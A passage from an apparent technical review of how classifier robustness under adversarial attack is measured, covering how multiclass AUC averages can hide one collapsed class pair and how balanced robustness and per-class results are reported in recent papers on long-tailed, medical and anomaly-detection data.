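If the attacker alters only one class, the tester can avoid this problem by looking, one message at a time, for the version that lowers the average most. This works because each altered message is compared only with unaltered ones. If the attacker alters several classes, the version of a message that lowers the average most may depend on how the others have changed.

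### One pair collapses and the average barely moves

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 messages, 7,000 are legitimate, 2,990 are advertising and 10 are phishing. Every Â(i|j) is 0.99 before the attack. Criminals then disguise all ten phishing messages so well that Â(legitimate|phishing) and Â(phishing|legitimate) both fall to 0, while the values for the other pairs stay the same.

| Measure | Before | After |
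|---|---|---|
| Legitimate and phishing | 0.99 | 0 |
| Phishing against the rest | 0.99 | 0.296 |
| Legitimate against the rest | 0.99 | 0.987 |
| M | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Macro one-vs-rest | 0.99 | 0.758 |
| Weighted one-vs-rest | 0.99 | 0.987 |

The filter now ranks every phishing message as more legitimate than any real mail, yet the weighted average AUC has dropped by only 0.003. Even the AUC for phishing against the rest is well above 0, because phishing still scores higher than most advertising.

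When the AUC of one pair of classes collapses, M drops clearly with three classes but only slightly with many. If one pair's AUC falls from 0.99 to 0 and the rest stay at 0.99, M is 0.968 with ten classes and 0.9898 with a hundred. Reporting the lowest pairwise AUC next to the average would reveal the collapse in every case.

### Balanced robustness on long-tailed data

Most research on multiclass attacks measures accuracy instead of AUC. One branch studies long-tailed data, in which a few classes are common and many are rare. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) traces this branch to RoBal, a training method from 2021.

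Wang, Guo and colleagues, in *TAET*, a paper from the 2025 CVPR conference on computer vision, objected that studies of robustness on such data still relied on ordinary accuracy, which the common classes dominate. They proposed balanced robustness, the mean over all C classes of the share of attacked images that the classifier still labels correctly:

balanced robustness = (1/C) × Σ TP′ᵢ / (TP′ᵢ + FN′ᵢ)

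TP′ᵢ is the number of attacked images from class i that the classifier labels correctly, and FN′ᵢ is the number it labels incorrectly. The measure is balanced accuracy on attacked images.

The TAET training method begins with 40 rounds of ordinary cross-entropy training and then trains on attacked images. In the second stage, it gives every class equal weight, penalises differences in loss between classes, and puts extra weight on classes with a high loss. It identifies weak classes by loss rather than size, because a class with many examples can also be hard to recognise.

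The table shows results on a version of CIFAR-10 whose most common class has ten times as many training images as its rarest. Attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The last two columns show the share of attacked images from two of the rarest classes that the classifier labelled correctly.

| Training | Balanced accuracy, no attack | Balanced robustness, PGD-20 | Balanced robustness, AutoAttack | Ships, PGD-20 | Trucks, PGD-20 |
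|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 65.8% | 20.2% | 19.6% | 3.9% | 4% |
| MART | 58.3% | 30.1% | 26.0% | 8.5% | 9% |
| AT-BSL | 72.7% | 26.9% | 25.3% | 21.7% | 19% |
| TAET | 74.7% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 36.3% | 27% |

TAET has the best averages in the table and the best results on both rare classes. MART has higher balanced robustness than AT-BSL under both attacks but recognises fewer than half as many attacked ships and trucks. Balanced robustness is a macro average, so high scores on some classes can offset low scores on others, and Wang and colleagues were right to publish results for each class too.

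TAET's advantage was much smaller on DermaMNIST, a set of about 10,000 skin lesion images in seven classes. Its balanced robustness under AutoAttack was 21.7%, compared with 21.0% for AT-BSL. All the methods' results varied widely on the rarest lesions.

Balanced robustness uses only the final labels, so it doesn't show whether a class failed because its scores fell just below those of another class or because the attack destroyed the ranking. A later paper, *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026), also measures accuracy under attack, overall and for the rare classes.

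### Multiclass AUC under attack in recent studies

Few papers from 2025 and 2026 appear to report a multiclass AUC under attack. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports macro one-vs-rest AUCs for its main experiments but balanced accuracy for its attacks. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 4/255, balanced accuracy was 0% for models that relied on fragile image features and between 57% and 74% for models trained on attacked images. An accuracy of 0% does not determine how far the AUC fell.

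In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to redraw X-rays so that a classifier would miss every disease the patient had.

| Classifier | AUC, no attack | AUC, PGD | AUC, redrawn images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.832 | 0.564 | 0.488 |
| ResNet | 0.781 | 0.503 | 0.453 |
| EfficientNet | 0.799 | 0.496 | 0.444 |

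Pal and colleagues call this task multiclass, but a patient can have several of the 15 diseases at once, so the task consists of 15 two-class problems. A single AUC for each classifier and attack can't show which diseases the classifier stopped recognising. This seems to matter, because in their examples two pixel-based attacks made a classifier label an X-ray with fluid around the lungs as normal, while it labelled the redrawn version as emphysema, another lung disease.

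Their figures may also overstate the classifiers' weakness. The researchers kept successful attacks for the evaluation, and leaving out failed ones would lower the AUC. A clinician's reading stayed the same for only 73.8% of the redrawn images in the task with 15 diseases, against 95.9% in a task with one disease. So for about a quarter of the images in the 15-disease task, the attack may have changed the visible signs of disease and not just fooled the classifier.

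*Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports AUC for each class as well as the average, which reveals differences that the average hides. In one experiment on CIFAR-100, each of 20 classes in turn served as the normal class, and a detector had to flag images from the others. The experiment was therefore a series of two-class tests rather than a test of one multiclass classifier. The average AUC fell from 76.9% without an attack to 51.7% under PGD with 100 steps, which suggests random guessing. But the AUC for individual classes ranged from 29.6% to 75.5%, so some detectors still worked while others ranked most pairs of normal and anomalous images in the wrong order. For a stronger attack, the paper gives an average of 60.7%, but the 20 values in the same row average 50.2%. Readers can find this mistake only because the paper includes the values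 for each class.
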